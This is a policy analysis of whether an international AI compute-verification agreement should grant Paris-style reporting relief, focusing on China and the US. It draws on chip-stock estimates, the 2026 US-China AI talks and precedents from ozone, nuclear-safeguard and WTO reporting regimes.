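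The concession on past years would make purchases harder to check. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips equivalent to about 218,000 H100s before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. If states had to provide purchase records only from 2024, China would still have to include any of these chips that work in its count of current chips. But the verifier would have no purchase records to compare with that part of the count, so China could leave out some of them with little risk.

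If a state were excused from both error estimates and quality checks, a verifier could not easily tell its careless mistakes from concealment. Even specialists can make large honest mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent. That error was about 250 times the size of the 4,000-chip omission.

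The concessions on projections and on the effects of policies would do little harm. An agreement on training would apply to the chips a state has now, and outsiders can see large data centres being built. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, partly because satellite images show another building under construction.

### National totals instead of sites and runs

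China already publishes a national total for its compute. According to Tao, the figure for June 2025 was 788 exaFLOP (10^18 operations) per second at 16-bit precision, roughly the peak speed of 790,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, this hardware could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for a thousand training runs of 10^25 FLOP or twenty the size of Grok 4's. Nobody could tell from the total alone whether Chinese companies had done any of these runs.

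Even the total is hard to interpret. A reader's comment below the ChinaTalk article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That is double the figure from six months earlier, but the real growth could be much smaller if the two figures don't count the same chips at the same precision. A list of chips by type and site would show whether they do.

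The checks that a verifier could make depend on how far the state breaks the total down:

| Check | National total only | Chips by site | Chips by site, plus runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the chip count with production and sales | Works roughly | Works | Works |
| Finding undeclared data centres | Fails, with no declared sites to exclude | Works for large sites | Works for large sites |
| Counting a random sample of chips | Fails | Works | Works |
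| Limiting the links between chips | Fails | Works | Works |
| Accounting for chip time | Fails | Fails | Works, if other uses are also on record |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Fails | Fails | Works, if the state kept its records |

A list of sites lets inspectors visit and count chips, but at a large site the verifier also needs to know how the chips were used. In 90 days, the 81,000 H100e at Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use only 4 percent of that, so the verifier would have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' time to rule one out. Such a run would be even harder to rule out at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so the same run would take about 0.3 percent of the chips' time there.

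The Paris concession on key categories, which lowers the threshold from 95 percent to 85, is a milder form of relief on detail. The same rule for chips would let a state with 2 million of them report 300,000 in little detail instead of 100,000. These chips would still be in the total, so the verifier would know they existed. But 300,000 chips could perform 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than the Grok 4 run, and the verifier would have little idea what they had done.

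### Reviews from a distance and slow replies

If a state used relief to avoid a visit, reviewers could work only from documents and the state's answers. They could check whether a declaration was complete and its figures consistent, but they could not confirm that the chips were in the building, that there were no extra ones, or that the slow links between groups of chips were in place.

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia's records of the company's data centres covered only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved where the remaining 50,000 went. If Megaspeed had declared 136,000 chips, a reviewer with only the import documents would have found no discrepancy.

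Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready, so an agreement that waived visits today would lose its main backup for them. Remote tools may one day make visits less important.

Slow replies would matter more for AI than for climate because a training run can finish while the verifier waits. With Paris relief, a country gets three weeks instead of two to answer reviewers' questions. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at the assumed speed performs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one week, so the extra week is enough for a run at more than twice the EU threshold. The country also gets three months instead of one to comment on the draft review, and three months is as long as the whole run in these examples. A run could also finish before the review starts. China's climate review began almost eight months after China filed its report,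 which is enough time for two consecutive 90-day runs.

During a delay, a state could also move chips or delete the saved copies of a model. Baker and colleagues point out that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A right to answer late would weaken that inference, because during the delay a state that was hiding something would look the same as one with too few staff.

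### Whether outside sources could fill the gaps

A supporter of relief could reply that governments would not have to rely on the declaration, because few companies make advanced chips, large data centres are visible from space, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers may uncover the rest.

For national totals, this is a good argument. A second article by ChinaTalk estimated the stock from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts did not compare results until they had finished. Both estimates could still be wrong, but the top of the first article's range is only 2.7 times the bottom. A three-year-old declaration would be off by that much if the stock grew by a factor of just 1.4 a year. Other governments would therefore learn little from such an old total beyond what they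 could estimate themselves.

The argument is much weaker for smaller amounts. ChinaTalk's range is 3 million H100e wide, or 750 times the 4,000-chip omission. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. One criminal case against people at the server maker Supermicro led ChinaTalk to raise its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on China's AI clusters as a lower bound because they cover only part of the country's infrastructure, much of which is opaque.

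Trade records can reveal signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. But an investigator would still have to find out who has the servers and how they are being used.

This can take a long time, as it did in the Supermicro case between the American government's hold on shipments to a suspicious buyer and the public charges. Many cases never come to light. In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and the authorities detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled compute, with a median of about 25 percent. Nobody knows whether a similar rate would apply to undeclared data centres, but if it did, a state would have about a three in four chance of keeping one secret.

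Satellites would probably not find the omitted chips either. A site with 4,000 H100s needs about 4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and that one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They also say that if a state actively hides a site, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

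Insiders and intelligence agencies are the outside sources most likely to reveal a particular training run, rather than a group of chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and a small site needs few people. Intelligence agencies may know far more than the public estimates suggest, but other countries find it hard to check what an agency tells them, and the agency may prefer to protect its source. A government could therefore be certain of a violation and still fail to convince the other parties.

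### Which reliefs an agreement could tolerate

Relief that is harmless in one agreement can ruin another. In an *information exchange*, states tell each other about their compute but accept no limits on it. A *cap* prohibits training runs above a certain size. A *halt* stops all large training runs, including those a cap would allow.

The table rates each form of relief on its own. Relief is *tolerable* if the agreement would still work, and *serious* if it would weaken an important check but leave others. It is *fatal* if a state could break the agreement's main rule while meeting all its reporting duties and would probably escape detection. An information exchange has no such rule, so no relief in that column is rated fatal. The ratings are judgments based on the calculations above, and some are close calls.

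| Relief | Information exchange | Cap on runs | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projections or estimates of policy effects | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| No purchase records for early years | Tolerable | Serious | Serious |
| No error estimates or quality checks | Tolerable | Serious | Serious |
| Slow replies | Tolerable | Serious | Fatal |
| 0.2 percent of chips left out | Tolerable | Tolerable at 10^27, fatal at 10^25 | Fatal |
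| Little detail on 15 percent of chips | Tolerable | Fatal | Fatal |
| No visits | Tolerable | Fatal until remote checks improve | Fatal until remote checks improve |
| Whole types of chip left out | Serious | Fatal | Fatal |
| National totals only | Serious | Fatal | Fatal |
| Figures three years old | Serious | Fatal | Fatal |

An information exchange can still work with most of these gaps because states mainly want a rough picture of each other's capacity. Old figures are still a serious problem, since outside estimates would often be better. A recent national total would be more useful because other governments could compare it with their own estimates and ask the reporting state to explain any difference.

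Slow replies are less damaging under a cap than under a halt. If a state exceeds a cap, inspectors can prove it later from the state's records, provided it is required to keep them. A halt is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, so proof is too late once training has finished.

Small omissions are also worse under a halt because the thresholds would be lower. The proposal by Scher and colleagues, which comes closest to a halt, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor groups of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s. The 4,000 omitted chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a week and would make up 250 groups of 16.

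If a halt also stopped the production of new AI chips, the stock would stop growing, and a three-year-old count might be nearly right. But the verifier would still not know how the chips had been used during those three years, so the rating stays the same.

Reliefs can also do more harm together than separately. Missing quality checks are a serious problem, but inspectors can still correct the count if they can visit and count the chips themselves. If the state may also refuse visits, nobody outside it can correct the count.

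## Judging whether a frontier AI power qualifies for relief

To qualify for relief under the Paris Agreement, a country must count as developing and must need the relief in the light of its capacities. China meets the first condition under the climate treaties. An AI agreement would start without lists of developed and developing countries, so its drafters would have to borrow them from another treaty or let each state classify itself. The second condition concerns a government's ability to collect and report particular facts, and a country can have that ability, for example to count its chips, even if it is years behind its rival in AI.

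### What China has asked for

No clear public record shows a Chinese official asking for lighter reporting on AI. China also does not seem to have applied the climate principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities* to AI. Under that principle, all countries share a duty but developed countries must do more. A Chinese claim to relief is hypothetical for now, but it is easy to imagine given China's climate report.

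Chinese leaders have mostly talked about control and cooperation. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi called for a global framework based on consensus, and for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The memo also quotes China's ambassador to the UN, who in 2023 wanted stronger detection and evaluation over the whole life cycle of AI. None of the quotations suggests that developing countries should report less. But MIRI chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had little reason to include a request for special treatment.

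The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Lingua Sinica, a site that tracks China's international agreements, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, but no major Western economy. The site's short summary of the agreement mentions a "people-centered approach" to AI but no duty to report, though it could have left one out. If the organisation adopted reporting rules with a Paris-style test, nearly every member could claim relief, because Russia and Belarus are the only members listed in Annex I of the 1992 climate convention.

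Lingua Sinica also describes a 2025 statement by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India. The statement affirmed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and promised respect for national sovereignty. A government that disliked inspections could cite the promise on sovereignty. Citing equal rights would help it less, since other countries could answer that equal rights come with equal duties.

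*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the closest thing to a Chinese proposal for relief. It recommends "phased governance pathways for capacity-constrained countries" and sorts developing countries into four groups. Most African Union members put development first, Southeast Asian countries balance rules set elsewhere, and India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek their own rules. Small island states mostly work through larger organisations.

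China is in none of these groups. Cai and Guan mention it alongside the United States and the European Union as a technologically advanced actor. Their report shows that a Chinese scholar can argue for relief for poorer countries without assuming that China should have it too, though the report isn't government policy.

### Keeping the status without the benefits

In trade, China has already separated its status as a developing country from its claims to special treatment. In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). This treatment gives developing countries concessions such as longer deadlines and smaller tariff cuts. WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, and Chinese officials said that China still was one.

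Only nine months earlier, China had used at least eight of the sixteen Paris concessions. So the same government can claim to be a developing country in two places, use the benefits in one and decline new ones in the other. An AI agreement could likewise let China join as a developing country and promise not to use the relief, so the parties wouldn't have to agree on whether China is one.

The WTO statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covered only new concessions and let China keep those it already had. The United States had also pressed China on the subject for years. Secrecy about compute may matter much more to China than a longer deadline for a tariff cut, in which case China would want more in return for giving up relief.

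### Whether China could count its compute

China said in its climate report that the data ended at 2021 because its statistics were slow. It would be hard for China to give the same reason for compute, since Chinese authorities published a national total for June 2025 before the year was over. They must have collected the figures from data centres or estimated them from something like sales. The total shows that some part of the government already tries to count compute, but it doesn't prove that a list of sites exists, because outsiders can't tell which method was used.

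Regulators also know many of the companies that would have to report. Since August 2023, China has required companies to register public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Shanghai announced three newly registered services at the start of June and Beijing announced two in July, according to headlines on Yicai's Chinese business news page *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Registration covers services rather than training runs, so a company that trained a model only for its own use would not have to register. But since China can make companies register their chatbots, it can probably also make them report the computing used to develop them.

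The size of the job depends on the smallest data centre that a state must declare. A simple division gives an upper limit:

most sites possible = chips in the country ÷ reporting threshold

By ChinaTalk's estimate, about 1.8 million H100e are in China.

| Threshold (H100e per site) | Most sites possible in China |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 18,000 |
| 16 | 112,500 |

The real numbers would be much lower, because large companies concentrate their chips. Horinger alone has about 81,000 H100e. Listing at most 1,800 data centres looks easier than preparing China's climate report, for which the country coordinated 32 ministries and more than 300 experts to cover everything from coal mines to rice fields. With a threshold of 16, even a capable government could miss some sites, so a request for extra time to find the small ones would be reasonable. But drafters would choose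 such a low threshold for a halt on training, and missed sites would do the most damage under that kind of agreement.

Cai and Guan cite a commercial directory that lists data centres of all kinds, with 4,438 in the United States, about 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. Another source they cite puts the American number above 5,400, so these figures are rough, and the Chinese one may be too low. Still, they suggest that the United States would have several times as many buildings to check as China, though this would not prove that the country lacks capacity.

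China would have real difficulty accounting for some of its chips. Epoch AI could not connect about 1.1 million chips in China to particular companies, which suggests that many owners are small or hard to identify. A government can demand information that a research group cannot, but only from owners it can identify. Smuggled chips, which make up about a quarter of ChinaTalk's central estimate for the chips inside China, are a harder problem because their owners may be hiding them from everyone.

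Chinese companies also rent more than a third of their compute abroad, by the same estimate. Officials in Beijing cannot inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but the Chinese customer could report its contract and bills. Foreign subsidiaries with unclear owners would take longer to sort out.

The mixture of chip types is easier to deal with, because a state can list how many chips of each type it has and leave the verifier to convert them into a common unit.

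| Information | What China could already use | What might be missing | Is capacity relief justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | National totals and chipmakers' sales records | Smuggled chips and small owners | For a short time, with an estimate of what is missing |
| Large data centres | Company and electricity records | Little | No |
| Small data centres | Some company records | A complete list | For a short time |
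| Compute rented abroad | Contracts and bills | Some foreign subsidiaries | For those subsidiaries only |
| Large training runs | The companies' own records | A rule that makes companies hand them over | No, apart from time to pass the rule |
| Uses of other chips | Cloud companies' records | Methods that a rival would trust | No, because every state has this problem |

The right response to the last row is a later start date for everyone, because verifiers don't yet have reliable ways to confirm what chips were doing. Giving extra time only to developing countries would wrongly suggest that the others were ready.

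On this evidence, China would have a decent case for narrow, temporary relief but a poor one for any relief that hides large data centres or training runs. The strength of its case would not matter under the Paris procedure, because each developing country judges its own need and reviewers may not question that judgment.

Eligibility for relief would vary by country. Lesotho and Mozambique, both founding members of the new Shanghai organisation, could fairly claim to have few officials to spare, and they probably have few AI chips to hide. The United Arab Emirates also counts as developing under the climate treaties, but it is rich enough to hire whatever experts it lacks. If it built frontier-scale data centres, it would have no better claim to relief than China.

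### The best case for relief

A Chinese negotiator might first argue that China should get relief because it started later. Developed countries had been reporting their emissions for decades when the Paris system began, and developing countries needed time to catch up. Similarly, American companies led in AI, and the first large Chinese AI data centres came later.

This argument is good in climate policy but weak in AI verification. No country has ever filed an international declaration of compute, so none has decades of practice. A later start in building AI also means fewer old records to search. China would have trouble tracing chips that its companies bought before any duty to report existed, but so would the United States, which has many more such chips.

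The negotiator could then point to export controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they built up their own supply, and that they were probably many years behind. Cai and Guan report a similar gap in private AI investment, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The negotiator could argue from these gaps that the weaker country should not carry the same burden.

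The burden of reporting grows with the number of chips and data centres, so a country with fewer of them has less to report. But export controls make part of the list harder to complete, because they encourage smuggling and push companies to use many kinds of domestic chip. China could reasonably ask to correct its first count later without penalty, which is a much smaller concession than permission to leave the uncertain chips out.

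The same facts may support a better argument, which is that when two rivals reveal their strength, the weaker one can lose more because the stronger one learns how far ahead it is. China might want something in return, such as easier access to chips. That would be a matter for bargaining, and looser reports are a poor concession because they damage the agreement that both sides are making concessions to get.

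China might also lack trained people. Neither it nor any other country has a corps of compute inspectors, but the agreement's own inspectorate would do most of the inspecting. China would need people to compile the list, answer questions and accompany inspectors. Inspectors can test a long list by checking a few hundred chips, so a modest staff could handle the visits if the sites were large. China already trains officials from other developing countries in climate reporting, so it should be able to train its own officials for this work.

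The most serious argument is that Washington could use China's reports against it. If China declared that its companies rented 3,000 chips in a particular Malaysian data centre, American officials could look up the owner and ask whether it had a licence. Recent events support this fear. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and rented compute on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". The department could have used an honest declaration to identify which rentals to restrict.

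A Chinese negotiator would be right to raise this. But the argument assumes that China has the information and could report it, so it isn't about capacity.

### When a state can report but does not want to

The Paris reporting tables already have one code for flexibility, used when a developing country lacks capacity, and another for confidential figures. But nothing stops a country from choosing the wrong code, and reviewers would have to accept its explanation.

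Drafters could learn more about whether a state qualifies for relief by offering it two things: help, such as money, software and trained staff, and confidentiality, so that inspectors see its figures but other governments don't. A state that lacks capacity would benefit from the help but not from secrecy about figures it doesn't have, while a state that fears export controls would benefit from confidentiality. A state that refuses both may be hiding a violation, or it may distrust the inspectors, so a refusal is a reason to ask further questions but doesn't prove a violation.

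Confidentiality can go quite far before it spoils the check. A state could deposit its list of chips in a locked form:

1. It writes one line for each group of chips, with the type, number and location.
2. It adds a random number to each line and computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the line. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the line and testing their guess.
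3. It gives the inspectors all the codes and the total number of chips, and keeps the lines.
4. The inspectors pick codes at random. The state reveals those lines and lets the inspectors visit.
5. The inspectors compute each code again to confirm that the line is unchanged, and then count the chips.

As with counting chips on site, a sample of about 300 lines would usually be enough to expose a list in which 1 percent of the lines were false. Inspectors would see only those 300 locations, so most of a list with a few thousand lines would stay secret.

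Random checks can't find a data centre that was never on the list. To find one, inspectors would still need sales records and satellite images. If a building looked suspicious, they could ask the state to reveal the building's entry on the list. A building with no entry would either be an undeclared site or need another explanation. But the state would learn from each request where the inspectors were looking.

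This would meet much of the Chinese objection, because American officials wouldn't receive a list of rented chips as long as the inspectorate kept its information confidential. That would be hard to guarantee, since inspectors would remember the locations they learned and intelligence agencies would be tempted to recruit the staff. A promise from Washington not to use reports for export enforcement would help a little, but China would have trouble proving a breach.

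Relief would also keep less secret than it seems to, because outsiders already know about some of the largest data centres, including Horinger. A declaration would still reveal the types of chip at these sites and what the chips were used for, and those details are worth protecting.

Relief also fits poorly with the language that both governments use about each other. Xi says the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), and Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" before the Shenzhen meeting. Paris relief is available to only one group of countries. Confidential inspection could be the same for both countries, and American companies would probably want it at least as much as Chinese ones.

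### The United States under the same test

The United States fails the first part of the Paris test, since no treaty counts it as a developing country. The second part is harder to judge. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If an agreement required this information now, American officials might truthfully say that they had no general power to demand it.

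A lack of legal power is a kind of incapacity, but a country can fix it by passing a law. It is also partly self-inflicted, like the gaps in China's climate report after Chinese authorities stopped publishing coal statistics. Both countries should get time to pass the law before the first declaration is due, but no exemption afterwards.

The United States would be more likely to refuse openly. It could say that some data centres serve its military or intelligence agencies, and that no foreigner may know where they are or what they do. The reason a government gives for hiding a cluster makes no difference to the verifier, because an American agency could use a hidden cluster for a prohibited training run as easily as a Chinese agency could.

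Security exceptions pose another danger because any state can use them. If the United States kept its military data centres out of the count, China would ask for the same right and would no longer need to call itself a developing country. The two governments might find it convenient to accept each other's gaps. Each could defend the deal at home as fair, but neither could tell whether the other was keeping to the limit.

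American officials currently object to global governance of AI, not only to the details of reporting. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). American opposition is therefore currently a bigger obstacle to compute declarations than any Chinese request for relief.

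### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). None of the agreements made public so far requires either country to report its chips, data centres or training runs.

The September meeting produced the most on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. Both governments agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The texts match closely, except that the American one refers to super intelligence and the Chinese one to AI. Neither government promised to share specific information.

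Trade negotiators lead the dialogue. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Bessent led the first conversation on AI as part of their regular trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This may speed things up, because both men have access to their leaders. But the same officials discuss both AI risks and trade disputes, which would not reassure a government worried about how its reports might be used.

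Bessent described his plans for the next stage on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Sharing a testing method is different from sharing a particular model's results, and neither would reveal how much compute a country has.

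In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks. The following day, Bessent announced the understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne says this understanding also requires other safeguards, but only for military use. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety in general. The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, so the broader claim remains unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the promised November session took place separately from the summit. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article, still described it as due that month.

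The incident channel comes closest to a duty to report. But an alert would cover one event, while a compute declaration is a complete list that a state must keep up to date. Even the duty to send alerts is vague. The White House did not define "incident", and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

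Some people in China want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, wrote in October that China and the United States should decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly and with what information. The piece, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also asks what should happen to a country that fails to send an alert, and it does not suggest an easier standard for China. These are a commentator's proposals, not Beijing's negotiating position, but they go further than the Paris Agreement, which has no penalty for a late climate report.

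If the governments do set deadlines for alerts, the first real dispute about capacity may be over needing extra hours instead of extra years. A government can warn another only about problems it knows of, and it will often depend on a company to notice and report them. If the company reports late, China or the United States could truthfully say that it was unable to send the alert in time. Both countries would need rules requiring companies to report quickly to their own government, which would remove most of that excuse.

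## Writing a relief clause for an AI agreement

If an AI agreement used the Paris procedure, a frontier AI power with a weak case for relief could still take it, because nobody would be allowed to test the claim. A drafter who wants to prevent this must first decide what relief should depend on. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, nuclear safeguards and the trade reviews of the World Trade Organization (WTO) all use a different test from Paris, and each has had its own problems.

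### What relief should depend on

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries extra time to cut their use but hardly any relief from reporting it. The official text, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, covers any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first gases the treaty controlled, either when it joined or at some point before 1999. Such a country could postpone the limits for ten years, as long as it stayed below that level in the meantime.

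UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* requires every party to send yearly figures on production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. Developing countries get later base years for one group of gases but otherwise report like everyone else, so other governments could follow what a country did with its extra time.

The test had flaws. A country of 1.2 billion people could consume 360,000 tonnes a year and still qualify. The country's later limits depended on its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, which gave it a reason to consume more in those years. Yearly reports also did not stop cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI inspectorate could not rely on atmospheric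 measurements to detect cheating in this way, because a training run leaves no trace in the air.

An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's principle of making concessions without loosening reporting requirements. Copying its ten-year delay would be a mistake, because a stock of chips growing by only 40% a year would be 29 times as large by the end. Counting chips per person would also work badly. China has roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.3 per thousand people, and Singapore would exceed that rate with 8,000.

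Nuclear safeguards instead base relief on how much nuclear material a state has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, introduced a *small quantities protocol* in 1974. The protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures for states with little or no nuclear material, which spared dozens of governments a lot of paperwork.

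The IAEA's Board of Governors decided in 2005 that the protocol had become a weakness. According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too many duties. A state did not have to file a first report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not inspect, so the agency had no good way to find out whether the state was below the limit. A state could also build a reactor and keep its relief until nuclear material went in.

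According to UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East*, the agency would have preferred to abolish the protocols, but the Board chose to modify them. The new version, set out in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), restores the requirement for a first report and the agency's right to inspect. A state loses the protocol when it exceeds the quantity limits or decides to build or authorise a nuclear facility, whichever comes first.

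The Board could not impose this text on states that already had the old one, so the IAEA had to ask each of the 76 states with protocols in force in 2005 to agree to the change. In June 2025, 13 states still had the 1974 version, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws any conclusion about whether those states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use.

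Saudi Arabia shows how long a state can keep outdated relief. The Arms Control Association reported that it signed its protocol in June 2005, while the Board was discussing the weakness. The IAEA was then investigating Saudi Arabia and several other countries as possible customers of a nuclear smuggling network. Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would give up the protocol, and VOA reported its formal request in July 2024, after years of talks with the agency. The protocol ended that year.

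The WTO reviews the trade policies of small members less often than those of large ones, but it does not exempt them. Annex 3 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* originally set a review every two years for the four largest traders, every four years for the next 16 and every six years for the rest, and the least developed countries could have longer. The WTO reviews China as often as the United States, even though China has developing-country status. Karlas and Parízek (2019) studied the first twenty years of reviews and found that participation rose markedly and that the reviews covered a very high share of world trade.

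But the workload grew with the membership. Edwards explains in *Changing the TPRM* that the WTO made the reviews less frequent in 2017 to deal with a backlog. It added a year to every interval, and DFAT's *Trade monitoring and reviews* gives the current intervals as three, five and seven years. The extra year cut the frequency of reviews by a third for the four largest traders, the members that mattered most, and by only a seventh for the smallest.

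Frequent reviews also don't make a government fill the gaps in its reports. When the WTO reviewed China in 2024, 72 members spoke and China received over 1,500 questions, compared with 19 written questions on its climate report. The WTO's *Concluding remarks by the Chairperson* still records considerable scepticism about how complete China's subsidy reports were. Bermingham and Delaney report in *WTO says China is backsliding on key reforms and lacks transparency* that WTO staff also found that China lacked transparency on subsidies. Under the WTO treaty, these reviews are not a basis for enforcing trade rules, so members could do little more than complain.

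| System | Who gets relief | What becomes lighter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Developing countries that say they need it | Content of reports and form of review | Nobody may test the need |
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries with low use per person | Limits, for ten years | A very large user can qualify |
| Small quantities protocol, 1974 text | States with little nuclear material | Most reporting and inspection | Inspectors cannot check who qualifies |
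| WTO reviews | Members with a small share of trade | Frequency of review | Reviews cannot force out missing facts |

The revised nuclear protocol is the best starting point for an AI agreement. The damage that a gap in a state's reports could do depends on how many chips the state has, and its income or treaty status is a poor guide to that damage. The WTO's idea of checking the largest members most often is also worth adding.

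Some proposals for AI already reduce reporting for states without large data centres, because they require declarations only above a certain number of chips. But most of these proposals set the threshold for each site, so a state with fifty sites just below it could have a lot of compute and declare none. Cai and Guan's "phased governance pathways" would instead give countries with limited capacity more time. This would suit a country with few officials, provided that it still declares its chips.

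### Setting the number

Relief is safe if the state's chips could not complete a prohibited run before inspectors next check them. This gives the largest number of chips at which a state should qualify:

number of chips = limit on a run ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds between checks)

An H100 at full speed performs about 3.2 × 10^22 operations in a year. If the agreement prohibits runs above 10^25 FLOP and inspectors check every year, it would take about 320 chips to reach the limit between inspections. Assuming full speed leaves a margin, because at a more realistic 40 percent, 300 chips would need more than two and a half years to reach the limit.

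The number of chips a state can have and still get relief changes in proportion to the agreement's limit on training compute. An agreement that prohibited only training runs above 10^27 FLOP could give relief to states with 30,000 chips. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the number would be about 30, and a single university might have more than that. A halt on training would therefore leave very little room for relief.

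States below the threshold could still pose a risk together. If one company rented 300 chips in each of ten countries and managed to combine them, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. Relief should therefore not cover chips used by a large customer, even in a country with few chips.

### Who decides, and what every state must still report

If each state judges its own need, the rule is easy to administer and accept, but it allows the kind of false claims that cannot be detected under the Paris Agreement. A technical body with wide discretion could examine each case more closely, but governments would lobby it, and a state that lost its case would suspect that its rivals had influenced the decision.

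The better choice is to write the test into the treaty and let the inspectorate check only the facts. The ozone rules contain a modest precedent. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a country that wants to change its base-year figures must justify the change to a committee, which confirms the reasons before the parties approve it. Approval by all the parties to an AI agreement might take months, so the inspectorate's finding should apply at once, and the state could appeal afterwards.

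As the failure of the 1974 nuclear text showed, an inspectorate can't check a state's total if relief exempts the state from all reporting. An AI agreement should therefore require every state, with or without relief, to at least list all its chips by type and site, give advance notice of large purchases and new data centres, and give inspectors access. For a country with 200 chips in four universities, the list would have four or five lines.

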